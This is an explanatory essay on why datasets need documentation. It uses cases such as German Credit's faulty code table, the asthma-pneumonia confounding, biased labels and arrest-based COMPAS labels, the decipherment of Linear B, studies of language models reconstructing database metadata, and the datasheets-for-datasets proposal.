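The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Borrowers paid every instalment on time for 700 of the loans, and paid late or defaulted on the other 300. Another 20 columns describe the borrower and the loan. The dataset has been available since 1994 from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to test new methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviews 558 articles on whether algorithms treat groups of people equitably. German Credit appeared in 35 of them, making it the third most popular dataset in the field.

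Most of the columns contain codes such as A34, which mean nothing without the code table, Hofmann, in *German Credit data*. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that many of the table's entries were wrong. The repository then published a corrected version of the dataset, and its page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors in the coding information" of the original. The corrected version mostly keeps the numbers and drops the letter, so that A34 becomes a 4 in the column for credit history. Some of the entries changed a great deal:

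| Column | Code | Original table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | A14 | no account | 200 marks or more |
| Credit history | A34 | critical account, or credits at other banks | all credits at this bank paid back duly |
| Savings | A61 | under 100 marks | unknown, or no savings account |
| Housing | A152 | owns | rents |
| Most valuable property | A121 | real estate | unknown, or no property |
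| Personal status and sex | A92 | woman: divorced, separated or married | woman: not single, or man: single |
| Personal status and sex | A93 | man: single | man: married or widowed |
| Personal status and sex | A94 | man: married or widowed | woman: single |

The original table also had the codes for foreign workers reversed, so anyone who believed it would have thought that fewer than 5% of this German bank's borrowers were German.

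The errors in the sex column did the most damage to fairness research. Under the original table, A92 was the only code for women that appeared in the data, so researchers counted 310 women and 690 men. A fifth code, for single women, didn't appear, which would have been odd among 1,000 borrowers. The corrected table shows that the data include 92 single women, whom the original table had listed as married or widowed men.

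The 310 supposed women include an unknown number of single men, who can't be separated out because the bank's data use the same code for both. Leaving aside widows, whom the corrected table doesn't list under any female category, the dataset contains 598 borrowers who are certainly men, 92 who are certainly women, and 310 who could be either, so the number of women could be anywhere from 92 to 402. Researchers using the original table had counted the 92 certain women as men.

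Fabris and colleagues cite eight studies from 2020 and 2021 that ran experiments on German Credit with sex as a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which an algorithm should not discriminate. Researchers in such studies typically train a model to predict who will repay, compare its predictions for men and women, and report how far a new method narrows the gap. With German Credit, the gap was between borrowers coded A92 and everyone else. The method may well have narrowed that gap, and it may narrow others too, but the experiment can't show that it made lending fairer to women. Fabris and colleagues call such results "noisy at best".

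The errors don't affect every result. A model's accuracy at predicting repayment stays the same, because the model receives the same codes however they are defined in the table. In the previous section's terms, the errors affected the data's reference and left its structure intact. They matter when someone tries to explain the model. In the credit history, A34 actually marks borrowers who had repaid all their loans at the bank, so one would expect a model to learn that it is a good sign. A researcher who looked up A34 in the original table would find "critical account" and report that having one helps people to get a loan.

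A wrong code table can be worse than none. Without a table, researchers would have had to leave the column alone or ask someone what it meant, but the original table gave them what looked like a usable variable for sex. The table's one sign of doubt is its entry for holiday loans, "vacation - does not exist?", but few people would have questioned the other entries because of it.

Users needed to know that code A92 includes single men, so the column does not show a borrower's sex. That information was public by November 2019, before the eight studies came out. Fabris and colleagues use the term "sparsity" for this problem, in which documentation exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's separate page for the original dataset still lists the old codes, so a researcher who follows a link there from an older paper could easily miss the correction.

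### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

A dataset with accurate values and a correct code table can still lead to a dangerous mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

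The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many internal numbers are very hard for a person to interpret. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each patient feature a single weight. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5.

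The project was also testing a method that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was alarming because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

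Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 6% with intensive care, and that 11% of those without asthma die. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the dataset shows a death rate of 6% with asthma and 11% without. A model trained on it will correctly predict that patients with asthma are less likely to die. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, these patients lose the treatment that kept their death rate low, and 20% or more may die.

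A test on other patients from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem, as with the readings from patients with suspected fever. Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They trained a new model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model learned the same pattern about asthma, and its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression. The pattern also held among the test patients, so removing it would probably have lowered the score slightly.

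The new model was at least easy to inspect, because it calculates a patient's risk score by adding separate terms for age, asthma and so on, plus ten terms for pairs of features. An expert can view each term as a graph and edit the term, so the researchers could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it to show a higher risk.

The project could also have dealt with asthma in the neural networks, for example by training them without that column, but it rejected them for patient care because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment, which could have led a network to recommend sending them home. This caution seems justified, because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk in the new model. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive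 care.

The explanation for the asthma result is partly inferred. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the project, reports that the doctors thought patients with asthma had "probably" gone straight to hospital or even to intensive care. They added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The dataset has 46 features for each patient, from age to chest X-ray findings, but none records how doctors treated the pneumonia. Researchers therefore can't use it to tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from intensive care and how much from arriving early.

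The note "Patients with asthma usually went to intensive care" would have prevented the best-known error but not the others. A more general note, "Patients whom doctors thought at high risk got more care, and the death rates reflect that care," would also have given users a reason to distrust the terms for lung disease and chest pain.

Not everyone would need that warning. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The dataset shows how patients with asthma fare under the care they normally get, which is what an insurer wants to know. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

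The same data contained a misleading value, like the 99 on the hospital ward. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients, because hospitals entered 0 when staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes nearly all healthy adults. Someone who dropped the zeros as missing values and averaged the rest would have described only patients with abnormal heart rates.

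### What the labellers did not know

Many labels are much less certain than the deaths among the pneumonia patients, because they record the judgment of someone who may have lacked the context to judge well.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to judge whether tweets were offensive, and told some of them that a tweet was probably in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Labellers who were told this were significantly less likely to call such a tweet offensive. Companies and researchers use labels of this sort to train programs that detect abuse. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on existing datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if an African American had written it.

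In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), John Pavlopoulos and colleagues had people label comments from discussions among Wikipedia's editors as toxic or not. Some labellers saw only the comment, while others also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. In one experiment, about 5% of the comments got the opposite label when labellers didn't see this context. The context made some comments seem more toxic and others less.

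If only a few comments in a hundred are toxic, changing five per cent of the labels could affect a large share of the toxic ones. But Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that giving programs the same context made them better at detecting toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on what labellers see, but not that adding context to a dataset will improve programs trained on it.

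A user of such a dataset would need a sentence like "Labellers saw each comment on its own and knew nothing about the author," but often there isn't one. R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues (2020) examined papers that had trained programs to classify tweets, and checked whether each paper said who the labellers were, what instructions they received and whether several people labelled the same item. The papers varied widely in how much of this they reported.

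When a program assigns the labels, users need to know what method it follows. GDELT's software uses a dictionary to label the participants in an event. If a news report refers to a group as "radicalized terrorists" but the dictionary lists the group as insurgents, GDELT records insurgents. Someone who used these labels to study how newspapers describe armed groups could mistake the dictionary's terms for the newspapers' own.

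The labels are also often wrong. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* compared 1,200 records from 2021 with the original articles. It judged the participants and type of event to be correct in about 56% of records from English articles and 53% of the others, even though it accepted incomplete entries as correct. With an error rate like this, removing every duplicate would still not have given FiveThirtyEight a reliable count of kidnappings.

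The quality of labels can also vary within a dataset. Racial Faces in the Wild contains about 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test whether face recognition works equally well for different groups. Its makers sorted the people by what they call "race" into Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African. According to Fabris and colleagues, the labels "Asian" and "Indian" come from the nationality listed for each celebrity in an online database, while a face-analysis program estimated who was "Caucasian" or "African". A researcher who finds more errors for Indian faces than for African ones is therefore comparing people chosen by nationality with people whom a program judged to look African.

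Users can misread a label in the COMPAS dataset even though every entry may be accurate. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica collected the records of people the program had scored in Broward County, Florida, to check it for racial bias. Fabris and colleagues found the dataset in 81 of the articles they surveyed. One column is supposed to show whether a person reoffended within two years, but a "yes" means that police arrested the person again. The "yes" entries therefore leave out people who reoffended but were not arrested, and can include people who were innocent.

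Suppose that 100 defendants live in each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but they arrest only 10 in the second. A model trained to treat arrests as the record of who reoffended will rate people in the first neighbourhood as three times as likely to reoffend as people in the second. A test on other defendants from the same neighbourhoods will not expose the mistake, because it also uses arrests to measure reoffending.

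## How much context can be recovered from the data alone?

FiveThirtyEight would have learned from one sentence of documentation that a single kidnapping could fill many rows. Without such a sentence, readers can try to infer the missing context from the data. They sometimes succeed, so data without context is not meaningless. The best-known success is the decipherment of an ancient script, and a recent study tried something similar on databases whose column names had been removed.

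### How Linear B became readable

Officials in Bronze Age palaces in Greece and Crete kept records on clay tablets, in a script called Linear B. Arthur Evans excavated thousands of these tablets at Knossos, on Crete. Fifty years later, nobody could read the script or even say what language it recorded.

Some of the signs were pictures. The classicist John Chadwick (1970) illustrates several "obvious ideograms" (signs for whole words) and a sign for a pig that varies with the animal's sex. A reader could therefore tell that a tablet listed pigs without knowing the scribe's word for them.

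Most signs stood for syllables, usually a consonant followed by a vowel. Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, studied how these signs combined and avoided guessing their sounds. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) explains that Kober's articles from 1943 to 1950 showed that the language was inflected, meaning that its words changed their endings to mark grammatical role. Her evidence included groups of three words that began alike, ended differently and appeared in similar places on the tablets. Palaima (2017) quotes Michael Ventris, the architect who deciphered the script, crediting Kober with the first systematic analysis of the documents.

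Latin can illustrate how word endings reveal relations between signs. Suppose someone who knows no Latin finds it in a syllabic script that drops the final s. The words *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* ("master") become do-mi-nu, do-mi-ni and do-mi-no, which differ only in the last sign. If the endings are vowels, those last signs must share a consonant. *Amicus*, *amici* and *amico* ("friend") become a-mi-cu, a-mi-ci and a-mi-co, so their last signs share a consonant too. And if both nouns take the same endings, nu has the same vowel as cu, ni as ci, and no as co. The reader can arrange the six signs in a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without knowing how any of them sounds.

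Kober began a grid like this for Linear B, and Ventris extended it. Davis and Bronzo write in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B* that more than 70 years after her death, no one had been able to describe exactly how she found the patterns behind the grid. They had to reconstruct her method from her archive.

The grid captures only structure. In the Latin example, a grid with the sound c for the first row and n for the second would fit the text equally well. Ventris needed facts from outside the tablets to find the sounds.

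An account from the University of Cambridge describes some of Ventris's clues. In syllabic scripts, signs for a vowel alone appear mostly at the beginning of words, and one sign was very common there, so it might be "a". Another could be "ni", judging by a related script from Cyprus deciphered in the 19th century. Ventris also guessed that certain words in the headings of tablets were Cretan place names, some of which might survive in later Greek sources. The harbour of Knossos was Amnisos, which in syllables would be a-mi-ni-so.

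Ventris could therefore look for a word with "a" as its first sign and "ni" as its third. He could check a match against the grid, because "mi" had to be in the same column as "ni". A match would also give him a sign for "so", the last syllable of ko-no-so, the spelling of Knossos given in the BBC's *Alice Kober*. The sign for "no" in that word had to be in the row of "ni" and the column of "so". A wrong guess would probably have failed at least one of these checks.

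Knowing how the signs sound is still not enough to know what the words mean. In a radio broadcast on 1 July 1952, Ventris announced that the tablets must be in Greek, a language scholars already knew. Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* quotes some of the words Ventris had recognised, such as *poimēn* (shepherd) and *khalkeus* (bronzesmith). By then he had found sounds for only about two-thirds of the signs. Nearly one-sixth are still undeciphered, many of them because so few examples survive.

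### Sounds without a language

Linear A, the Cretan script from which Linear B developed, records an unknown language. The Minoans used it from about 1800 to 1450 BC. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) explains that the two scripts share 60 syllable signs, so experts can guess how much of Linear A sounded but not what the words mean. Linear A is also harder to decipher than Linear B because fewer inscriptions survive, and many of them are inventories that reveal little about the language.

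In June 2026, AI Clambake reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, believed he had deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language, and that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work. In August, enikos.gr's *Ένα μινωικό μυστικό αποκαλύπτεται* (2026) reported a new reading of an inscription from Iouktas in Crete, which supposedly describes an unknown ritual and a forerunner of the god Dionysus.

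These claims don't seem to have settled the matter. In December, Altuntaş (2026) still called Minoan a lost language on the news site Arkeonews. The article describes a study of a clay disk from Crete that has its own undeciphered script. In the study, Brent Davis, one of the researchers who reconstructed Kober's method, gave experimental sounds to all 45 of the disk's signs and found that the text could closely resemble Linear A in linguistic structure. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know what either text means.

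### Restoring a database's documentation

Someone new to a company's database may find columns with cryptic names like "amt_minor". In *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, Helwig (2026) tested how much of the missing documentation could be restored by a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it.

The study used eleven databases from BIRD, a public collection for testing programs that answer questions from databases. People had already documented the columns, so Helwig could compare the model's answers with theirs. A program replaced the names of tables and columns with meaningless ones such as "c0" but left every value in place. The model then had to restore the documentation of 799 columns. This documentation included a fuller version of the name for 375 columns (such as "date of birth" for "dob"), a description for 653, and the meanings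 of codes for 278.

Helwig compared three methods for inferring what a column of data means. The first was a pattern-matching program that looked for familiar forms such as dates, without a language model. The second gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each column's most frequent values, data type and neighbouring columns, and required an interpretation. The third, Helwig's own system, Rosetta, also gave the model the results of automatic checks on the values, and encouraged it to decline when there wasn't enough evidence.

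The score is the share of the important words in the human documentation that also appear in the reconstruction. If the documentation read "patient body temperature" and the model wrote "body temperature", it would score two-thirds. Columns that a method declined to describe don't count towards its average, so Helwig reports separately how many it described. The main comparison covers 680 columns:

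| Method | Columns described | Fuller name | Description | Meanings of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching alone | 100% | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| Language model alone | 94% | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| Language model with checks (Rosetta) | 42% | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.292 |

The scores understate how much the methods recovered, because a good description can use different words from the original. Helwig had a language model judge 180 of the results without knowing which method had produced them. Those it judged to have recovered the full meaning scored only 0.554 on average. Occasionally a score is too high. The pattern-matching program got a perfect score for a column holding "the date of the match" because its output happened to call the values a 100% "match" for a date format.

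In a separate control, Helwig gave the language model the same task with the original column names visible and then hidden. With the names hidden, its score fell from 0.752 to 0.074 for fuller names and from 0.597 to 0.149 for descriptions, but only from 0.296 to 0.243 for the meanings of codes. The control probably covered a different set of columns from the main comparison, where the same method scored 0.223 for fuller names, so the 0.074 is best compared only with the 0.752.

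The fall for names is large partly because the test is easy when the name is visible. Anyone who sees "dob" can expand it without looking at the dates. The model may also have seen these public databases in training, in which case a familiar name would help it recall the documentation. But descriptions also became much worse. Much of the model's apparent understanding of the data came from reading the names. The meanings of codes depend more on the values, which the model could still see.

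Names can also mislead. In another test, Helwig named a column of ordinary whole numbers "credit_card_number", and the language model classified them as credit card numbers. Rosetta didn't, because valid card numbers have a check digit that can be calculated from the other digits, and these numbers failed that check.

The values did preserve a lot of structure. With all names hidden, the model still identified the contents of about three-quarters of 67 tables. Using only the values, a program that searched for columns whose values nearly all appear in some other column found 102 of the 103 declared links between tables, such as a column of customer numbers that refers to a list of customers. But it also found 655 other pairs that met the same criterion, and the search provided no way to distinguish the declared links from these.

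### Why it helps to decline

Rosetta's accuracy can't be compared directly with that of the language model alone, because the two averages cover different columns. Rosetta's average of 0.475 is more than double the model's, but Rosetta described only 42% of the columns, while the model alone described 94%. Some of the difference may arise because the columns Rosetta described were easier.

Helwig therefore compared the 283 columns that both methods described. Rosetta did slightly worse on these, scoring 0.335 against 0.423 for descriptions and 0.294 against 0.337 for codes. The checks had helped the model choose which columns to leave undescribed, but had not made it better at interpreting values.

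Rosetta chose fairly well which columns to describe. The model alone adequately described 48% of the columns that Rosetta described, but only 11% of those it declined. In a larger check, the model alone made about 7.5 false statements per hundred columns and Rosetta about 4, but when Rosetta did describe a column, it was wrong about as often as the model alone. Someone who has to rely on the result is usually better off with a blank entry than a wrong one, as the code table for German Credit showed.

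This advantage depended on how often the model declined to describe a column. When Helwig replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Rosetta described 82% of the columns and no longer scored better than the model alone. For instance, it described a column of football players' heights as body weights in kilograms. Helwig then changed the software to block descriptions of columns for which the automatic checks found no evidence, whatever the model wrote. The rule worked with every model tested, but it also blocked some correct descriptions.

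In a further test, Helwig used a hospital database with simulated patients and removed the list of what its medical codes meant. Gemini correctly decoded 128 of 134 diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a widely published classification of diseases. Hiding the prefix "ICD9:" made almost no difference. The model had evidently learned the published list, or texts that used it, in training, rather than working out from the patients' records that 493.90 means asthma.

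Gemini declined to decode any of the 44 drug codes when given them with their prefix. The registry that issues these codes assigns the numbers arbitrarily, so they don't indicate the drug. Claude attempted nearly all of them and got about nine in ten wrong. Without Rosetta's checks, it misidentified an acid reflux capsule as a high blood pressure tablet.

Helwig points out that decoding a published classification doesn't show that a model could decode a company's private one. The 99 on the invented hospital ward is a small private code. A model might well infer that it marks a missing reading, because many datasets use 99 that way, but it would be relying on other people's codebooks. If the staff had used 37.0 instead, the values would give little sign that any readings were missing.

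### Asking questions of a database

People usually want documentation in order to use the data, so Helwig also measured how missing names affect answers. The model had to turn plain English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Helwig ran each query and compared the result with the correct one. These tests used eleven databases from Spider, an easier collection than BIRD.

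Hiding all the original names reduced the share of queries that gave the right result from 92% to 42%. Nearly all of the wrong queries still ran, because a query that selects the wrong column is valid SQL, so the user would get a number and no warning. On BIRD's harder databases, accuracy without extra hints fell from 47% to 7%.

Rosetta again helped mainly by withholding answers. With all names hidden on Spider, it answered a quarter of the questions and got 75% of those right. A much simpler method did nearly as well. Helwig had the model answer each question five times and kept answers only for the questions where the five agreed most often. At the same rate of answering, 67% of these were right, against 69% of Rosetta's most confident answers.

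The documentation that Rosetta reconstructed did not help the model write queries. Only 22% of all queries, including those the model withheld, were right with the reconstructions, about half the share without them. In a larger version of the test, Helwig instead supplied descriptions based on the true names, and the share rose from 22% to 47%. The model could use good documentation but couldn't write enough of it from the data values alone.

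Other researchers have varied how much description a model gets when the column names are readable. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, used an archive of brain scans and 21 questions they had developed with experts. Their best model wrote correct SQL for 9 of the questions from the column names alone, and for 12 when each column had a short comment. The size of the gain is uncertain with only 21 questions, but all eight models they tested improved, by between one and five questions.

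One comment lists the possible values for a person's handedness as "Right, Left, Ambidextrous, or Unknown". A model needs this list to write a query for left-handed people, because a search for "L" or "left-handed" would find nobody.

Fitch and Kurtz also tried a richer format, an ontology, which formally defines the kinds of things in the archive and how they relate. The best model answered all 21 questions correctly using the full ontology. The best score fell to 17 without comments and labels, and to 4 when generic identifiers replaced the readable names. The perfect score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had revised the ontology by testing it on similar questions, but the sharp drop without readable names agrees with Helwig's results.

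More description doesn't always help, but details about a column's values can. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model selected facts about each column, including its meaning, range of values and usual format. On a smaller set of BIRD questions, the system got 67.5% right, but only 62% when ranges and formats were left out. Formats matter because a model that looks for school number "40" will find nothing if the database stores it as "0040".

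Adding the number of rows, the number of missing values or the minimum length of entries to this set reduced accuracy to between 65% and 66.5%. The differences are small and may be partly chance, so they are better evidence that the extra facts didn't help than that they did harm. Wang and colleagues expect better models to make more use of these facts.

A program can calculate ranges and formats from the values, so the data contains some useful context, but not all of it. The same researchers give the example of a column called "money" that contains whole numbers. Someone has to know whether they are dollars or cents, and whether the dollars are American or Canadian.

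### Meaning in the code

A company that wants its employees to get correct answers can give a model more than the values in its data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about OpenAI's data. More than 3,500 employees use the company's data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets. One employee complained of spending "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, since some include logged-out users and others don't.

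The agent draws on six sources of context, five of which are records that people or programs made outside the data values. The first consists of column names, data types, records of which tables feed into others, and past queries. The second is experts' descriptions of some tables and columns, including known problems. For the third, another program, Codex, reads the code that produces the tables. The agent can also search the company's messages and documents, and it keeps a memory of earlier corrections. The sixth source is the tables themselves, which the agent inspects when it has no existing information about a table or that information is out of date.

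Xu and colleagues write that a table's "true meaning lives in the code that produces it". Suppose two tables both have a column called "users", but the code for one removes everyone who reached ChatGPT through another company's product. The numbers in both columns might look equally plausible, and a reader could study them for days without discovering the difference that one line of the code shows. The code is a record of provenance, in the sense used earlier, and a fairly reliable one, because the table changes when the code does.

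Some context is found in messages and documents rather than in code. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an employee asked the agent why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent replied that a logging fault had caused the system to undercount use since 13 November 2025. An analyst who had only the table might have looked for reasons customers had lost interest. Rachel the oceanographer solved a similar puzzle by asking someone who had been on the cruise, but the agent depended on somebody having written the explanation down.

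Xu and colleagues say that these sources greatly reduce errors, but they publish no accuracy figures. In one example, the agent was still working on a question after 22 minutes without its memory, but finished in under a minute and a half with it. This is only one example, but it is plausible because the memory included which tables to use.

### Placing Latin inscriptions

Historians have long recovered lost context by comparison. To date a damaged Roman inscription, they look for parallels, which are inscriptions of known date and origin with similar wording or a similar purpose. In *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues describe Aeneas, a program they built to help with this. They trained it on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Given a new inscription, it finds parallels, suggests missing words, and estimates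 when and where the inscription was made.

Aeneas's dates were on average 13 years away from the ranges historians had assigned. It chose the right Roman province, out of 62, about 72% of the time. In a further test, 23 historians worked on inscriptions with and without its help. They found its parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. Historians using Aeneas also restored missing text and identified provinces better than either historians or Aeneas alone.

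Aeneas can suggest an origin for a stone with no recorded findspot because generations of scholars recorded the findspots and dates of many others. A similar program for Cycladic figures would have only a few hundred reliable findspots to learn from, most of them from a single site on Keros. Forgers also copied the proportions of museum pieces, so the program might assign a Bronze Age date with high confidence to a forgery made in the 1980s.

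## What does a datasheet ask, and why?

People who reconstruct a dataset's lost context are doing work that its makers could have done from memory. In March 2018, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues circulated a draft proposal that makers record this context in a datasheet. They refined the proposal for about two years and published the final version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in December 2021. The final version has 50 questions in seven groups, and each group ends with an invitation to add other comments.

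### The comparison with electronic parts

The name comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet. The datasheet for a capacitor, which stores electric charge, might give a capacitance of 10 microfarads, accurate to within 20%, and a limit of 25 volts. Engineers need these details because real capacitors depart from the ideal mathematical model, and a flaw that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. Gebru and colleagues argue that datasets are similar, because people build them into systems that may behave very differently from their parts.

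An early draft of the proposal adds that a hardware builder "would never buy a component that does not have a datasheet". But people who train models often use datasets without understanding their limitations.

The comparison explains the problem well, except that a component is easier to test than a dataset. An engineer who doubts the capacitor's 10-microfarad rating can measure it, and the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes standards for testing components. A reader can check a few facts about a dataset, such as the number of rows. But no test of the hospital ward's four temperatures would reveal how staff had chosen the patients, so a reader has to rely on someone who knows.

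Buyers of electronic parts can also insist on a datasheet, because they can usually get a similar part with one from another manufacturer. Researchers have less choice if only one dataset covers their subject. The German Credit dataset stayed popular for decades even though its code table was badly wrong.

Gebru and colleagues also make a comparison with drug trials, which fits the questions about people better. Trials that included too few women, old people or members of some racial groups led to drugs that were less effective or more dangerous for those groups. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration therefore promoted a plan to make trial results available by subgroup. Trial participants must also be told that a drug is experimental, and must consent. Nine of the 50 datasheet questions apply only to data about people, and most of those nine concern subgroups, privacy or consent.

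### The seven groups of questions

The first group of questions is about motivation. Makers answer "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and say who created and funded it. The question about purpose guards against treating records kept for one reason as if they had been kept for another. The transport agency whose card data left out cash passengers could have answered that it collected the data to take payments. The question about funding helps readers spot conflicts of interest, such as a company paying for the dataset on which its own product scores best.

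Composition is the largest group, with 15 questions. Makers first say what the "instances", or individual items in the dataset, represent. GDELT's makers should have answered "reports of events", which would have given FiveThirtyEight less reason to count each row as a kidnapping. Makers also say whether the data are a sample, whether the sample is representative, and whether "any information is missing from individual instances" and why. For the invented ward, they would answer that the data include only patients with suspected fever and that 99 marks a missing reading.

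Another question in this group is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" This question might not have exposed GDELT's duplicates. According to its documentation, GDELT would not include an event twice, so its makers might have answered no.

The questions about collection include whether the makers observed the data directly, got them from people's reports about themselves, or inferred them from other data. The answer guards against mistaking an indirect measure for a direct one, as when researchers treat arrests in the COMPAS dataset as a record of who reoffended. Makers also say when they collected the data and whether the content dates from the same period. If someone builds a dataset today from old news articles, a program trained on it may not recognize recent words.

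If a dataset concerns people, its makers say whether those people knew about the collection and consented to it, and reproduce the exact wording of any notice or consent form. Otherwise, a user could assume that people who agreed to one study had agreed to every later use.

The fourth group covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, which can remove something a user needs. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text converted into a "bag of words", a list of the words and how often each occurs. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same list, so nobody can use the data to study word order. Makers also say whether they kept the "raw" data and whether their software is available, so that a user knows whether they can go back and process the data differently.

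The proposal's appendix includes an example datasheet for Bo Pang and Lillian Lee's polarity dataset, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative that researchers use to train programs to recognise opinions. According to the datasheet, Pang and Lee counted four or more stars on a five-star scale as positive and two or fewer as negative, and discarded the reviews in between. A program could therefore score very well on this dataset even if it had never been given a lukewarm review.

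The fifth group is about uses. Makers say what people have used the dataset for, and answer the question "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" They also mention anything about its composition or collection that might affect future uses. A warning about the extra care in the pneumonia data would have fitted here, but someone would have had to realise that it mattered, because the questions don't identify which warnings future users will need.

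The questions about distribution cover licences, fees and third-party restrictions on the data. Without the answers, people might assume that they may copy anything they can download. For example, a university might publish press photographs for free while newspapers still own the copyright in each picture.

The last group of questions covers maintenance, including who looks after the dataset, how to contact them, and "Is there an erratum?" Makers also say what will happen to older versions and how users will find out that a version is obsolete. A good answer might have kept researchers from using German Credit's old code table.

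### Reflection by makers, informed choice by users

Gebru and colleagues mainly want datasheets to prompt dataset makers to reflect carefully on what they are doing, and to give users enough information to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. They also hope datasheets will help journalists, policy makers and the people whose data a dataset contains. A researcher who can't get access to a dataset could use its datasheet to build a similar one.

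Because the questions are meant to prompt reflection, makers should read those on composition and collection before they collect any data, even though they can answer most of them only afterwards. If the head nurse on the invented ward had read the question about missing information before the first round, staff might have left the cell blank instead of typing 99. The question about representative samples might have led them to measure the other sixteen patients too. A datasheet written later can warn users that those temperatures are missing, but staff can no longer take them.

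This is also why Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the process. They accept that automatic documentation is convenient, but think it would defeat the purpose of making people reflect. Even if a language model produced a perfect datasheet from a team's emails and code, the team would not have had to think about the questions.

The objection is much weaker for users. An analyst who needs to know that 99 means "no reading" has no reason to care who typed the explanation, as long as it is correct. Some answers, such as the number of instances, are better left to a program. The early draft suggested an interactive survey that would assemble a datasheet automatically from the makers' answers. This would save them some typing, but they would still have to think through the questions.

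### What product teams and lawyers changed

Gebru and colleagues first tested their questions on two well-known datasets and found gaps, repetition and unclear wording in the questions. They then gave a revised set to product teams at two large American technology companies and observed where the questions failed to produce useful answers.

One result was that they reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Many of the final questions still begin with "Is" or "Does", but include a request for a description or an explanation. A bare "yes" is often useless. If the ward's staff said only that some information was missing, a reader would still not know that the 99 stood for a missing value.

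The early draft ended with a section called "Legal & Ethical Considerations". It covered consent, possible harm and unfairness to social groups, and included a direct question about whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Product teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these appeared alongside other questions about the same stage of the work than when they were grouped in their own section. Gebru and colleagues therefore deleted the section and spread its subjects across the others. Consent, for instance, now comes up under collection, where makers are already describing how they got the data.

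A team of lawyers also reviewed the questions. On their advice, Gebru and colleagues replaced the direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions relevant to it. An engineer can say whether people received a notice and attach a copy, but is probably not qualified to make the legal judgment that the notice satisfies the GDPR. The company may also not want that judgment in writing.

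These changes probably produce more answers, but they leave more work to the reader. Makers used to have to say whether a dataset unfairly advantages or disadvantages "a particular social group". Now they say whether users should know anything to avoid treating people unfairly. A maker who hasn't looked into this could honestly answer the new question with "not that we know of". Readers also have to judge from the facts about consent whether the data was collected lawfully.

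Dataset makers can skip questions that don't apply and adapt the rest to their field. Gebru and colleagues would rather have an incomplete datasheet than none. In an early draft, they worried that organisations might delay publishing a datasheet to finish it, or leave out details that could embarrass them or help a competitor.

### What a datasheet is not

In a January 2020 version of the proposal, Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not replace a formal scheme for classifying datasets and is not a system for tracking provenance or versions, though a new version of a dataset should get a new datasheet. A datasheet also does not prove what a dataset contains. If it states that a collection has no duplicates, the reader learns what the collection's makers believe, or want others to believe, and may still need to check.

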